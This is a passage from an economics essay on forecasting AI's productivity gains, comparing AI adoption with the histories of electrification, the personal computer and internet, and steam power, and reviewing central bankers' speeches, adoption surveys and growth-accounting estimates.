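The paper cites electrification as a precedent, but the factory history fits only half of the theory. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) reports that productivity growth slowed in the 1890s as electricity arrived. But electric motors then supplied under 5% of factory power, so spending on reorganising factories around them was probably too small to slow national productivity growth. Most manufacturers had yet to reorganise and were waiting for old plant to wear out or for a power line to reach them.

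If firms are already paying to reorganise around AI, the gains should follow within some years, and today's weak statistics are mildly encouraging. If most are still waiting, forecasters can't use those statistics to predict when the gains will come.

Firms that adopt AI do seem to go through a dip in productivity. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau surveys of factories in 2017 and 2021. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in their index of AI use initially went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. When they used a statistical method meant to isolate cause and effect, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. That figure applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting, and they warn against reading it as typical. Over the following years, early adopters that survived grew faster on average. Among younger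 plants, the same increase in AI use went with about 2% higher growth in output per hour between 2017 and 2021.

The losses were real as well as statistical, with half-finished goods piling up and some plants shedding workers. About half of the TFP loss at older plants came as they abandoned management practices that had been working well. These findings cover AI used in factories before ChatGPT, so they are good evidence that the dip exists but weaker evidence of its size for today's systems.

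### When the clock starts

Daly built the February 2026 speech around electricity, citing both Devine and David in the footnotes. Daly started from the maxim that transformations take time. Nearly 100 years passed between Michael Faraday's generation of a current, around 1830, and electricity's effect on productivity growth. Inventors had to develop the light bulb, the motor and unit drive, and builders had to construct a grid. Firms then had to redesign production and retrain their workers.

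Daly then compared the histories of electricity and AI in a diagram with three stages: research, commercial use and the transformation of productivity. For electricity, the stages begin with the discoveries of the 1820s to 1840s, Edison's lighting in 1879 and the rebuilt factories of the 1920s. For AI, research runs from the 1930s to the 1950s and commercial use begins with machine learning in the 1990s. ChatGPT appears within the commercial stage, as a step in spreading adoption. Daly put two question marks in place of a date for AI's transformation of productivity.

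Daly said AI might take as long as electricity did, "but we are already well into it," counting nearly 70 years between AI's beginnings and ChatGPT.

In Daly's view, most firms have not yet reorganised around AI as factories did around electricity in the 1920s. Several lenders use AI to review the documents in a loan application and to check the finished file. This saves time and money, but Daly compared it to swapping a steam-powered motor for an electric one and leaving the factory floor unchanged. A bank that reorganised its lending might, for instance, decide simple loans while the customer is still filling in the form. Daly also allowed that generative AI may not be the innovation that leads firms to reorganise. In that case, today's chatbots would correspond to the first electric motors, which turned the old shafts, and the equivalent of unit drive would still be to come.

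The speech gives no date for the gains, but the other dates in it imply one. Each date in the table is the year of an event in AI's history plus the number of years from an event in electricity's history to 1920. Daly paired the events in the first two rows. The last two rows use equally plausible pairings that treat ChatGPT as the starting point.

| Start of electricity's clock | Years until 1920 | Start of AI's clock | Implied start of AI's gains |
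|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the principles, 1830s | about 90 | Foundational research, 1940s and 1950s | 2030s or 2040s |
| Edison's commercial lighting, 1879 | about 40 | Machine learning, 1990s | 2030s |
| Edison's New York power station, 1882 | about 40 | ChatGPT, 2022 | around 2060 |
| Electricity supplies 1% of power in the median industry, 1894 | about 25 | ChatGPT, 2022 | late 2040s |

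A ten-year projection made in 2026 would include the start of the gains under Daly's second pairing and possibly under the first. If the delay is counted from 2022, the projection would include none of them.

Jovanovic and Rousseau also had to choose a start date, and they wanted an objective rule for it. They noted that historians could date electricity from the light bulb of 1879, the power station of 1882 or the Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant of 1894, and information technology from the mainframes of the 1950s or Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. Under their rule, a technology's era begins when it reaches 1% of use in the median industry, which gives 1894 and 1971. They still had to measure use differently for each technology, taking electricity's share of horsepower and computers' share of the capital stock. A forecaster applying the rule to AI would first have to decide what to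 count. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 22.8% of US plants already used some AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but that the share was far lower when weighted by how intensively plants used it.

The choice of starting date should depend on what caused the delay. Faraday's successors spent the first fifty years turning a discovery into a product, and no factory owner could have shortened that wait by reorganising. The delay that worries forecasters began when firms could buy the product but gained little from it. By that reasoning, the 1830s and the 1950s are the wrong starting points, and the later rows of the table are a better comparison for generative AI. Those rows also give more pessimistic dates, which are right only if what held factories back after 1882 is also holding firms back now.

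### Which causes of the delay still apply

Much of the delay in electrification was physical. In North Carolina, being near a hydroelectric plant made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within 30 km. David and Wright date the real momentum to the years after 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities cut their prices and central power stations overtook generators inside factories. Firms in 2026 can use AI over an internet connection they already have. Capacity can still run short because data centres need chips and electricity. Barr named power shortages as one way that progress could stall.

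Buildings and machinery were probably the biggest obstacle. David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the fact that replacing factories that still worked did not pay. Damron found some evidence of this in mills that ran on water power, which had money sunk in their equipment and were less likely to electrify than steam-powered mills. Office software is much easier to replace than a multi-storey mill, though old systems still get in the way. Plants that used AI in 2021 tended to have cloud computing (computing power and storage rented over the internet), whereas having older in-house computer systems did not predict AI use. The claim that AI simply runs on the computers firms already own is therefore too strong, at least for manufacturing.

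Factories owned by corporations also electrified more readily than those owned by partnerships or individuals, which Damron suggests is because smaller owners could not raise the capital. Firms can rent AI by the month, so this obstacle has shrunk for ordinary office use. It remains in factories, which most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as their reasons for not adopting AI.

The delays caused by skills and management apply to AI almost unchanged. Workers have to learn when to trust a system's output, and managers have to work out what to change. With electricity, engineers took decades to work this out, although one was urging manufacturers as early as 1891 to use motors to distribute power inside the factory. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan, adding that the change it requires causes friction, especially in established firms.

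Wires, buildings and finance account for much of the forty-year wait after 1882, but they slow AI far less. None of these histories divides that wait among its causes, and nobody can say exactly how much to subtract. Still, a forecast that assumes the whole delay includes some of the time it took to build power lines and for old mills to wear out. The ECB's slow adoption path also includes some of that time, because it takes its pace from earlier general-purpose technologies.

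### Whether AI can do some of the reorganising

Software development is a useful case for judging whether organisational problems alone can delay the gains from AI, because programmers already had computers and connections and adopted AI early. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) nevertheless places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve. It argues that firms have adopted the tools but have not caught up in writing precise specifications, checking the code and deciding who is responsible for it. The paper offers this as an interpretation and does not measure the dip.

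One argument against expecting a similar delay is that AI may be able to help with its own installation, whereas an electric motor could not help its owner redesign the factory. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues more generally that AI can help prepare, carry out, monitor and check economic activity, as well as make workers more productive. It treats investment in AI and firms' use of it as preconditions for a deeper transformation, not as proof of growth.

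Barr's speech describes how the Fed uses generative AI to translate old code, write tests and move systems to the cloud. In a project to update hundreds of databases, the tools helped cut the time by half and found and fixed 30% more problems in testing than earlier migrations had. Old computer systems are one of the obstacles that still apply, so here AI was helping to remove a barrier to its own adoption. Barr thought many businesses were having similar success, but he gave no data.

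Updating a database is an easy case because engineers can test whether the new version works. A bank cannot test who should have the authority to approve a loan, or who should answer for a bad one. Managers have to decide, and staff whose jobs are at stake may resist. If AI speeds up only the technical part of a reorganisation, these decisions will limit how quickly it can happen.

Firms in the electrical era were also offered outside help with reorganisation. They did not gain automatically from unit drive, and in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. Even with such offers, unit drive did not become standard until after the First World War. But Detroit's engineers could do nothing about the shortage of power lines elsewhere or about mills that still had years of use left, and firms adopting AI mostly do not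 face those obstacles.

On this evidence, forty years is much too long a delay to assume for AI. A lag of several years is easier to defend for established firms, since the factories in the Census surveys went through losses and the early adopters that survived were growing faster within about four years. New firms could shorten the lag because they have no old routines to abandon, and younger plants in those surveys did better. The lag may also shrink as AI agents take over more of the technical work of reorganising.

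## The personal computer, the internet and the speed of adoption

Forecasters who think electricity's forty-year delay is too long for AI usually turn to the personal computer and the internet. Both spread recently enough that surveys tracked their use, so forecasters can compare AI's adoption with theirs. Officials who make this comparison have reached different conclusions. In February 2026 Barr cited St. Louis Fed research finding that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) spread through American workplaces about as fast as computers did after the launch of the IBM PC. A month later Lane said AI was spreading through euro area workplaces much faster than the computer or the internet had.

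They used different countries, different survey years and probably different starting dates. The disagreement matters because the ECB's forecast nearly doubles depending on the pace chosen.

### What a computer-era curve assumes

A firm that adopted computers in the 1980s had to buy a machine for each desk and software for each machine, and replace both every few years, so computers spread only as fast as budgets allowed. An internet connection was of little use to a firm until its customers and suppliers had one too, and telephone companies had to build the capacity to carry the traffic. Workers also had to learn new skills. These delays produce the usual S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow while equipment is expensive and few people can use it, speeds up as prices fall and users teach one another, and levels off once most people who want the technology have it.

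Most of these obstacles don't apply to AI, which needs little new equipment. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives two more reasons for AI's fast adoption: people can use it by typing or speaking without special training, and the models improve quickly. According to the report, the personal computer took about 20 years from 1981 to reach most American homes, and the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Anthropic sells the Claude AI models, so it benefits if people think adoption is fast.

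ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It could grow that fast because those people already had devices and internet connections. Comparing its adoption with the internet's therefore compares a service with the building of the network it runs on. ChatGPT also grew faster than Instagram and Spotify, which are fairer comparisons because they too could rely on existing devices. But they are less useful to a forecaster, because few people expect a photo or music service to change how other businesses work, such as how a bank organises its lending.

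Adopting AI requires skills, as adopting computers did. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues found in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that firms making little or no use of AI most often blamed a lack of AI skills, followed by concerns about data, privacy and ethics, and by incompatibility with existing systems.

### What the surveys have found

The St. Louis Fed research is by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024 they added questions about generative AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of the US labour market, and they have repeated them every quarter. They compared AI with the personal computer at the same time since launch and found that the early users of both had much the same mix of education and occupations. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, put the share of US workers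 using AI at 33% in mid-2024 and 45% in the second quarter of 2026.

The ECB bases its fast path on its Consumer Expectations Survey of euro area households, in which the share of employees using AI reached 40% in 2025. The share was 47% among those with a university education and 28% among the rest. Use was higher in a Korean survey, where 51.8% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026).

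Surveys of firms usually give lower figures. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey questions 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn from a sample of 1.2 million. When the bureau first asked about AI, in September 2023, 3.7% of firms had used it in the previous two weeks, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The share was about 10% in autumn 2025. After the question changed, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the round that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census data.

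Euro area firms look much further ahead if any use of AI counts. The 7% of significant users that Lane cited come from a 2025 survey of around 6,000 firms in 12 countries, in which Ferrando and colleagues found that about 70% used AI in some way, from experiments to full integration. Large firms were more likely to use it, at 87% of those with at least 250 employees against 60% of the smallest, but the share of significant users was 7 to 8% at every size. Size therefore helps to explain whether a firm tries AI, but not whether it relies on it. Nearly one firm in five in the Netherlands and Belgium reported significant use, so current technology allows more of it than the euro area average.

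### Why the measures disagree

American surveys from the winter of 2025–26 put AI adoption at between 12% and 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census and worker surveys with the Atlanta Fed's survey of business executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* adds a version of the Census result that gives more weight to large employers.

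| What the survey counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Employees whose firm uses any AI, according to executives | 78% | Allen |
| Employees whose firm uses language models, according to executives | 54% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who used it for work at least once in the past week | 35% | Allen |
| Employees whose firm uses any AI, according to the Census survey | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
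| Firms that use any AI, according to the Census survey | 18% | Allen |
| Workers who used generative AI for work every day in the past week | 12% | Allen |

Some of the variation between estimates comes from counting firms instead of workers. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If one bank with 10,000 staff uses AI and nine corner shops don't, 10% of firms use it but almost all the employees work for a firm that does. The 12% and 41% figures count individuals, so they don't include colleagues who don't use AI.

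Allen thought differences in the mix of firms sampled probably explained a considerable share of the gap between the Census and executives' surveys. They appear to explain less than that, because weighting the Census result by employees raises it from 18% to 32%, closing 14 points of a 60-point gap. Most of the rest must come from how the surveys word their questions and who answers them. Allen noted that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure.

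The wording of the question affects the Census adoption figures. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and measured adoption rose by 159% among manufacturers and by 47% in professional services between the old and new series. The jump among manufacturers reflects the new wording, since many were presumably already using AI in the office, which the old question did not count. Forecasters cannot join the two series into one adoption curve, even though together they cover the years a forecaster would want to compare with the 1980s.

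The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses purchase data from Ramp, which provides company payment cards. It reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, about twice the Census share. Ramp's customers are probably not typical of American firms, though, and a firm that pays for a subscription may hardly use it.

The widest gap is between any use and heavy use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and more than two thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week. Among American firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions.

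Historical figures for computers also mostly count anyone who used one at all. Any-use figures are therefore the right ones for judging whether AI is spreading faster than the computer did, but they are a poor guide to AI's effect on productivity.

### Making the same data look fast or slow

The ECB found that 40% of euro area employees used AI in 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Lane said computers took about a decade to reach a similar level, which would be around 1991 if that decade began with the IBM PC in 1981. By this comparison, AI appears to have spread a little over three times as fast as the computer.

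The same survey answers give different adoption speeds depending on the start date chosen for each technology. Esposito and Zhang count from 1977 for the computer, when the first mass-market machines appeared. On that basis, computers took 14 years to reach the 1991 figure, and AI looks almost five times as fast. Barr's speech dates the IBM PC to 1984, three years late. Counting from that year, computers took seven years, and AI looks a little over twice as fast. If AI adoption is counted from the commercial use of machine learning in the 1990s, as Daly proposed, AI took about thirty years and is the slowest of the technologies compared.

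ChatGPT's release is a reasonable date from which to measure the adoption of chatbots, because it was the first such product that most people could use. It is a worse starting point for AI as a whole, since more than a fifth of US manufacturing plants were already using some form of AI in 2021. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing generative AI with the internet when similar shares of people used them, whatever the year. The data suit this comparison because the European household survey has asked the same question, about use in the last three months, for the internet since 2002 and for generative AI since 2025. The method can show who uses each technology but not which one spread faster, because it leaves out time.

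Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, 45% of American workers were using AI, an average rise of 13 points a year. Growth was slower from mid-2024 to the second quarter of 2026, when adoption rose by 12 points, or six to seven a year. The slowdown could be a pause or the start of the flat part of the S-curve. Growth has also been uneven. Allen's figures for the worker survey show adoption at 31% in November 2024 and 41% a year later, with the fastest growth in the final quarter.

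In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large American companies. Willison redrew the chart with data up to October 2026 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Use among firms with 250 or more employees had reached 40.7% and was rising steadily, although a new survey question accounts for part of the increase.

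Extrapolating also requires choosing a growth curve. The Census figure rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in a little under eleven months. If it keeps gaining the same number of points each year, half of American firms will use AI by late 2029. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, they will by mid-2028. An S-curve drawn through the same two figures gives a date around the end of 2028. Firms' own plans offer a check that doesn't depend on historical precedent. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption had matched that. Such plans are useful for forecasting the next few quarters, but they don't extend to the end of a ten-year projection.

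### Whether newer technologies spread faster

Averages of past technologies may be a poor basis for forecasts if technologies in general now spread faster. Lane cited *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), which used a language model to pick out about 37,000 technologies from 18 million English Wikipedia titles and to extract dates and other details for each. About 25,000 of these belong to the industrial era. The typical lag between invention and widespread adoption fell from about 50 years early in that era to about five today.

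If AI followed the modern average, counting from 2022, it would be in widespread use by about 2027, much earlier than on the ECB's slow path.

But the tenfold fall probably overstates the change. An invention from 2005 that will take forty years to spread has no adoption date yet, so the recent inventions in such a dataset are disproportionately ones that spread quickly. Wikipedia also has more articles about technologies that succeeded, and a language model had to judge when each one became widespread. The decline itself is more credible than its size, since lags were already falling well before the most recent decades.

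Asirvatham and colleagues also found reasons why AI might spread more slowly than other modern technologies. In their data, technologies spread more slowly when they depend on academic research, have complex supply chains or need many complementary parts, and faster when firms compete hard or developers improve them step by step. These and other characteristics explained 23% of the variation in speed among technologies of the same period. AI has some characteristics of both kinds. Software spread less than 2% faster than other inventions of its time, so AI's speed may owe more to the period than to anything special about AI.

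### Whether firms or the technology set the pace

On 16 November 2026 the Fed held a conference in San Francisco to inform its task force on productivity and jobs. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), economists told Fed chairman Warsh that use of AI was "wide but shallow" and that firms were determining how fast it spread. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists the economists Nick Bloom of Stanford, Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, and Cecilia Rouse, president of the Brookings Institution, on a panel that Warsh moderated. Bloom also worked on the four-country survey of executives.

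Good evidence supports their view. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, linked the US worker survey to detailed occupations and tasks. Workers in many occupations used generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half did. People who did very similar work and could buy the same models made different choices, so the models' capabilities can't be the only limit on adoption. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, also found that adoption among American firms was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

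An experiment in the ECB's firm survey supports the same conclusion. About 80% of firms underestimated how many of their competitors had invested in AI, by an average of 18 percentage points. When researchers told some firms the true figure, those firms raised their own planned rate of AI investment by nearly two percentage points. The AI models hadn't changed, so underestimating their rivals' investment had partly been holding these firms back.

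Technology executives gave Warsh a different picture at the same conference. They described major productivity gains, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's effect (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). The programme included the heads of the payments company Stripe and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Their firms employ many programmers and can change quickly, so even if their accounts are accurate, a forecaster may learn little from them about the average employer.

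A stronger argument for the technology's side comes from how AI improves. A firm that bought a computer in 1985 kept that computer until it paid for another. When an AI company replaces the model behind its service, every customer gets the new one at about the same time without buying equipment. The gain from each use can therefore grow while the number of users stays flat, which an adoption curve can't show. (A faulty update also reaches every customer at once, which was not a risk with machines that firms bought one by one.)

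This effect could be large. In the earlier illustration of the ECB's slow path, with 40% exposure, 40% adoption and a 12% cost saving, AI raised TFP by 1.9% over ten years. If better models also cut the remaining labour time on those tasks by 8% a year, the rate found in the *Scaling Laws* experiments, and labour starts at 57% of costs, the saving after ten years is about 37%. The TFP gain is then about 6%, with adoption still at 40%. If adoption instead rises to 78% and the saving stays at 12%, the gain is only 3.7%.

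The 8% comes from experiments on selected tasks, and ordinary users may not take advantage of a better model. The US worker survey offers a rough test. Models improved between November 2024 and November 2025, and the share of workers using generative AI every day grew by 32%. The share using it at all grew at almost the same rate, so daily users remained about 29% of all users.

How much people use AI becomes a weaker measure of its effect as AI agents do more of the work. If a programmer spends ten minutes giving an agent a task that takes it hours, a survey of time spent using AI would record only the ten minutes. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Fed staff paper, cites evidence that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks. It also concludes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national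 productivity so far appears small. Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that, in most of the economy, the pace of productivity gains has depended on how quickly firms and workers adopt AI. This is less likely to remain true where agents can do whole jobs without anyone changing their habits.

### What each reading does to a forecast

If firms set the pace, the figures for any use of AI, which make it seem to spread faster than the computer did, are too high to use in the task formula. Three measures of American adoption from the same winter give very different results. With the same 40% exposure and 12% saving, an adopted share of 78% gives a TFP gain of 3.7%, 41% gives 2.0%, and 12%, the share of daily users, gives 0.6%. A forecaster who thinks firms set the pace will also expect more of the gain to come after the fifth year, because firms still have to reorganise, and will expect training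 and advice for firms to make it come sooner.

If the technology sets the pace, the cost saving has to rise over the forecast period instead of staying fixed. Forecasters would need to repeat the experiments with each generation of models, and the history of the computer would be little help in estimating the size of the gains. Gains would also arrive earlier, which strengthens the case for assuming higher potential output now, but that assumption would be a serious mistake for a central bank if the gains didn't come. Warsh said at the November conference that growth could stay well above its long-run average if AI broadens the generation of ideas (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). He also warned that disappointing returns on AI investment could lead to a slowdown.

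Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, but on average executives predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is just under half a point a year. If they mean output per worker, it corresponds to roughly 0.3 points of TFP growth, the bottom of the ECB's fast path. So the people who decide how quickly firms adopt AI expect gains closer to the fast path than the slow one, though few of them have seen any gains so far.

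## Steam: how large the gains are and who receives them

Steam has a longer record than any other technology that forecasters compare with AI. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and economic historians have traced its effect on British growth up to 1910. Officials can use the same record to forecast that AI will bring small gains for a long time, that it will eventually transform living standards, or that workers will miss out for decades.

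### How much steam added to growth

Economists measure a technology's contribution with growth accounting. They split growth in output per worker into the part that comes from more equipment per worker and the part that comes from TFP. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, did this for steam alone by adding two effects:

> steam's contribution = (growth in steam power per worker × engine owners' share of national income) + (yearly saving from cheaper steam power ÷ GDP)

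Steam power per British worker grew by 3.9% a year both between 1800 and 1830 and between 1870 and 1910. In the first period, owners of steam engines received 0.4% of national income from them, so the extra power added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. In the second, they received 2.2%, so the same growth in power added 0.09 points. The real annual cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, which saved 1.8% of GDP and added another 0.05 points a year.

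Crafts made the same calculation for railways and added the two together. The steam figures below are his revised ones, from *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020). His first estimates for the last two periods were lower, at 0.38 and 0.21. The electricity figures follow *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001), and the computing figures are estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

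| Technology | Period | Points added to growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | about 0.35 |
| | 1919–1929 | about 1.0 |
| Computing, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent, and even then it was smaller than that of computers between 1974 and 1990. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done so for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this difference in method accounts for a little under 0.2 percentage points a year, which would still leave computing ahead.

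Most of these figures also leave out indirect gains, such as better ways of organising work. The exception is electricity in the 1920s, where redesigned factories account for about 0.7 of the 1.0 points. Crafts calculated an upper limit for steam by crediting it with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, which would add 0.22 points a year. This overstates steam's contribution, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power.

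Steam was slow to affect the economy because early engines were expensive to run. Watt's engine burned about two and a half times as much coal per horsepower as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, which needed boilers that could withstand the pressure. In a Lancashire textile mill, the annual cost of a horsepower was £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, and fell to £8.0 by 1870. Many manufacturers therefore kept their water wheels. In 1830 steam and water each supplied 160,000 horsepower.

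Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, concluded that general-purpose technologies typically take a long time to affect growth, with computing the exception. Officials often cite Solow's remark about computers to present computing as a third case of delay, alongside steam and electricity. On these figures, computing is a poor example because it already accounted for half of American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much more.

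### The Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimates in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in an 1845 book and accused industrialists of growing rich on it.

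In Allen's explanation, new machinery raised the return on capital, so profits rose first. He assumed that investment came out of profits and rents, so the shift of income away from workers also funded more machinery. While capital was scarce for what the new methods required, its owners took most of the gain. Around mid-century investment caught up, and wages began to rise with productivity. Allen set aside other explanations, such as war, bad harvests and the Corn Laws (tariffs that kept food expensive), because his model reproduced the pause in wage growth without them.

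Crafts disputed both the length of the pause and its cause, using better estimates of British GDP that became available in 2015. In his figures, output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840, and what workers could buy with their pay rose by 27%. When he adjusted wages for the prices of what the country produced, instead of the prices of what workers bought, they rose by 40%, almost as much as output per worker. The two measures differ because manufactured goods such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper relative to the things workers spent their money on, such as bread.

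The second measure determines how national income is divided. Crafts estimated that labour's share was 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it had fallen to 44% by 1860. Profits grew from 17% to 31% of national income, but mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%. Crafts argued that any pause in labour's share came in the late eighteenth century and was shorter and shallower than economists had thought.

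Crafts has the stronger case on labour's share. Allen later used contemporary tables of income by social class to estimate it at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The two disagree much less about living standards. Even in Crafts's figures, workers' purchasing power rose by only 14% in the sixty years to 1830. He attributed this to slow productivity growth, which left little to share out. Other historians have built wage series that show faster growth, though neither Allen nor Crafts found the alternatives he examined convincing.

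If Allen is right, owners of capital could take most of a large productivity gain from AI for decades, until investment catches up. On Crafts's account, the Industrial Revolution is evidence only that wages grow slowly when productivity does, so economists need other evidence of what happens when a technology replaces labour quickly.

Steam is unlikely to have caused the pause in wage growth on either account. Wages stagnated while steam was adding 0.02 percentage points a year to growth, and they rose much faster in the decades when it added most.

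Particular trades also fared differently from the average. Handloom weavers' earnings fell from 276 pence a week in 1805, their best year, to 75 pence by 1830 as power looms spread. The number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Meanwhile, the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

### What officials take from steam

Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey used steam in his May 2026 speech partly to explain why Britain has grown so slowly. He described growth as a series of waves, each driven by a general-purpose technology, with gaps between them. The gaps arise because a technology adds less to growth once it is used everywhere, and the next one takes time to develop. Bailey thought such a gap was a reasonable explanation for slow growth since the financial crisis, alongside the legacy of the crisis itself, later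 shocks and slower population growth. His example of a difficult period between waves was late Victorian Britain.

Crafts had tested and rejected the idea that Victorian growth slowed because steam was running out. Growth in industrial output per worker fell from 1.5% a year in 1831–71 to 0.8% in 1871–1911, but the contribution from adding steam engines in industry rose over roughly the same periods, from 0.11 to 0.20 percentage points. In the whole economy, steam's total contribution fell by only 0.1 points after 1870, while the productivity slowdown Bailey was explaining is about two points. Computing contributed much more than steam, at least in the United States, so its fading could explain more, but the Victorian case gives that argument little support.

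Bailey also used steam's eight-decade delay to argue for patience. An article published by the IMF (2025), discussing how long such technologies take to have an effect, likewise cites Crafts's finding that steam's gains came only after 1830. Both leave out the cause of the delay, which was that the price of steam power did not fall for thirty years. By contrast, Bailey himself noted that developers now replace an AI model after three or four months.

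Forecasters who use steam's delay also leave out how small its gains were. A forecast based on both would show almost no gain from AI until about 2100, and then at most 0.4 points a year. Official forecasts are much less cautious. Even the ECB's slow path, converted to labour productivity, adds about 0.3 points a year in AI's first decade, more than steam added in any period before 1850. Investment Week's *BoE’s Bailey* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Bailey was saying AI had already started to benefit the British economy, and its headline credits AI investment. Productivity gains could still be a long way off, because spending on new equipment and buildings raises output during construction.

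On jobs, Bailey told the BBC in December 2025 that the Industrial Revolution "didn't cause mass unemployment, but it did displace people from jobs". He guessed that AI would have a similar effect and called for training, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England’s Bailey Warns* (2025). This comparison considers total employment but not pay, so a weaver who found other work would count as a success whatever the new job paid.

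In the May speech, Bailey also said that real wages stagnated from the 1780s until the 1840s as skilled workers' wages fell and factories took on unskilled workers, including children. He contrasted this with electrification, after which real wages rose more quickly and inequality fell. His footnotes cite Allen and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, whose account relies on Allen's. He did not cite Crafts's objections or mention that historians dispute this longer estimate of the pause in wage growth.

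Bailey then listed four ways AI could affect employment. It can replace people, create new tasks for them, or cut costs so that firms sell more and hire more. It can also mostly replace labour, so that profits rise relative to wages and only some skilled workers earn more. This list is more useful to forecasters than the historical precedent, because they can check each effect against current data. At least two of the effects occurred together in the Industrial Revolution, when handloom weaving collapsed and lower-middle-class work grew.

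In January 2026, the US president's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to a more optimistic feature of the period, the way industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. The paper considers whether AI could cause a second divergence and describes how far the United States leads in investment, models and computing capacity. It presents deregulation, data centre construction and technology exports as ways to keep that lead.

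Living standards did eventually break with the past: in Crafts's figures, British workers' purchasing power rose by 35% between 1830 and 1860, after rising by 14% over the previous sixty years. But a forecaster making a ten-year projection in 1780 would have been right to leave this out. The break also owed less to steam than the comparison implies. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", and the IMF article describes AI in much the same way. If that is the relevant similarity, a forecast of a second divergence depends on how much AI speeds up research, an effect that the task formula behind most official numbers leaves out.

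The Council also calculated that AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. It likened this investment to nineteenth-century railway building and suggested that its scale seemed to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect. But heavy investment is weak evidence of large gains. Britain's railways were worth 30% of its GDP by 1855, yet Crafts estimated that they added only 0.26 percentage points a year to productivity growth at their peak.

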